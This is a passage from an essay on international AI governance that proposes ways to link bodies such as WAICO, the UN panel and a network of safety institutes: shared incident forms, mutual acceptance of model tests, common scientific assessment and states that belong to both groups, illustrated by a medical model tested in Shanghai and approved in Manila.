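This variety burdens small states the most. If each body required 30 working days of paperwork and meetings a year, five would require 150 days, or about two-thirds of one official's year. A ministry with two people working on AI would have much less time to regulate it. Roberts and colleagues see the same danger for civil-society groups, which often lack the resources to attend several forums.

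*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a 600-page book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that analyses AI governance partly as a regime complex. Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN body that counted the states outside the main AI initiatives. He praises the analysis but objects to the book's constant talk of what "we" should do, because the word obscures differences between states that write rules, states that receive them, and companies that build the systems. He finds only one substantive paragraph on the Global South and a few pages on China, and admits that readers could accuse his own review of the same omissions.

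Chesterman argues more broadly that companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law, but merely "called on" companies to respect human rights. Chesterman accepts that states keep real power through export controls and markets, but his criticism still applies to any plan for linking institutions. If WAICO and the institutes' network agreed to exchange test results, they would have little to exchange unless national laws made developers hand over the records.

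A regime complex is probably what governments will accept, but that is a weak reason to leave its bodies unconnected. Four kinds of link between them would deal with most of the damage caused by their separation.

### Four ways to link the bodies

**A common incident format** is the easiest link to set up. The UN, WAICO and the institutes' network could each keep collecting their own reports but accept the same short form. Each incident would also need a shared reference number so that several reports of the same failure aren't counted as separate failures. A health ministry would have to learn only one procedure, though a common form wouldn't oblige anyone to report.

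**Mutual acceptance of tests** would let one country's regulator use results from another country's laboratory. The OECD has run such a system for chemicals since 1981. National inspectors check that laboratories follow agreed methods, and governments in the system must accept the resulting safety data. Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa take part although none belongs to the OECD. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

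Governments in the system accept the data but still decide for themselves whether to allow the chemical, which is the system's most useful feature for rival blocs. China and the United States could likewise accept a measurement without endorsing each other's laws. Acceptance of AI measurements would need stricter time limits, because a developer can update a model overnight, whereas a chemical stays the same. It could end after six months or at the next significant update, whichever came first. Inspectors from both blocs should visit the laboratories, since neither side would trust the other's inspectors alone.

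**A shared scientific assessment** already exists in the UN panel's reports. WAICO, BRICS and the institutes' network could agree to start from the panel's findings and publish their reasons when they disagree. Roberts and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the OECD could provide such an assessment for economic and social questions, preferably at the request of a more representative group such as the G20. The UN panel now has a broader mandate than the OECD, but the United States voted against appointing its members. American officials might prefer to use the same evidence without naming the panel. That would still be better than each bloc relying on different facts. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, even if they agreed on what the risks are.

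**Countries that belong to both groups** can carry methods between them. Kenya, for example, could show WAICO how the institutes' network tests models in Kiswahili, then tell the network which problems WAICO members find in their own languages. Both groups should agree beforehand that Kenya may pass on published methods but not another member's confidential results. Otherwise each might suspect Kenya of working for the other and stop telling it anything. Both groups should also pay for the extra staff, because Kenya's work would benefit everyone.

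A state that depends on one patron may be unable to keep its role as a link between institutions. Kazakhstan is well placed to explain Pax Silica's supply rules to WAICO members, but it could do little if Washington carried out the reported threat. A designer should look for at least two linking states and make sure the other three links work without those states.

### A model tested in Shanghai and sold in Manila

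Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell a medical model to hospitals in the Philippines, which belongs to Pax Silica but is not on WAICO's published list of members. A laboratory in Shanghai has asked the model 1,000 questions in Chinese and English and judged 2% of the answers dangerous. Both countries take part in a system of mutual acceptance.

The laboratory sends Manila the questions, the answers, the scoring rules and a digital fingerprint of the model (a short code calculated from its files). If the hospitals run the model on their own machines, they can use the fingerprint to check that it is the version the laboratory tested. If the company runs the model on servers in China, the hospitals can't check this, so the contract should require notice of every update and let the regulator repeat the tests at any time.

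The Philippine regulator then asks 100 new English questions of the same kind, because the company could have trained the model on the old ones. It will query the Shanghai report if five or more answers are dangerous. If the true rate is 2%, there is about a 5% chance of a needless query. If the true rate is 10%, the regulator has a 98% chance of noticing the discrepancy.

The check finds three dangerous answers, so the regulator accepts the English results. But the Shanghai laboratory didn't test the model in Filipino, which many patients will use to describe their symptoms. The model gives nine dangerous answers to a separate set of 100 questions in Filipino. The regulator in Manila approves the model for English only and sends the Filipino results to Shanghai, where the company can use them to fix the fault.

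If a full test costs $200,000 and a check costs $20,000, a company that sells in ten foreign countries would pay $200,000 for checks instead of $2 million for repeated tests. An American company could likewise save money by sending its test results to Indonesia. Small countries would gain most, because companies often don't pay for a full test in a small market.

The accepted results only show how the model performed, so the Philippines would have to decide separately whether to let its hospitals depend on a Chinese supplier and risk American objections. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding and concerns supply chains, so it doesn't by itself forbid the purchase, but Washington could attach conditions to its investments in the country. If Manila refused the model for security reasons, it should say so, because faulting the Shanghai test instead would damage the system for everybody else.

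### Telling useful overlap from fragmentation

Analysts can learn more about fragmentation by tracing a test result or an accident report through the system, or by looking at how an official spends a working week, than by counting institutions. The number of institutions is a poor measure because two bodies that check each other can be safer than one.

| What to check | Useful overlap | Fragmentation |
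|---|---|---|
| Test results | A second bloc accepts them after a short check | The company must repeat every test |
| Incident reports | A warning to one body quickly reaches the others | Each body knows about different accidents |
| Reasons for joining | A new body offers help that the old one lacks | States join it to escape a duty elsewhere |
| Failure of one body | Another can take over its work | Its records and contacts disappear |
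| Work for small ministries | One report serves several bodies | Officials write the same report several times |

By these standards, Pax Silica and the institutes' network overlap harmlessly. Seven of the network's ten founders have signed the Pax Silica declaration, but Pax Silica deals with supplies and the network with testing. WAICO and the network are more likely to conflict, because WAICO plans to harmonise technical standards and the network is developing common testing methods. If they settle on incompatible methods, Kenya will have to follow both or choose between them.

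States' reasons for joining are the hardest to judge, since a government that wants to avoid a duty will rarely admit it, but its later conduct gives some evidence. A state that joins WAICO and keeps sending experts to other groups' joint tests probably wants more options, whereas one that joins and then stops reporting incidents to other groups may be trying to avoid its duties.

Officials could run an annual exercise to test the links for sharing incident reports. Kenya could send an invented accident report to one body and record how long it takes to reach the others, which details are lost, and whether anyone in Washington or Beijing replies.
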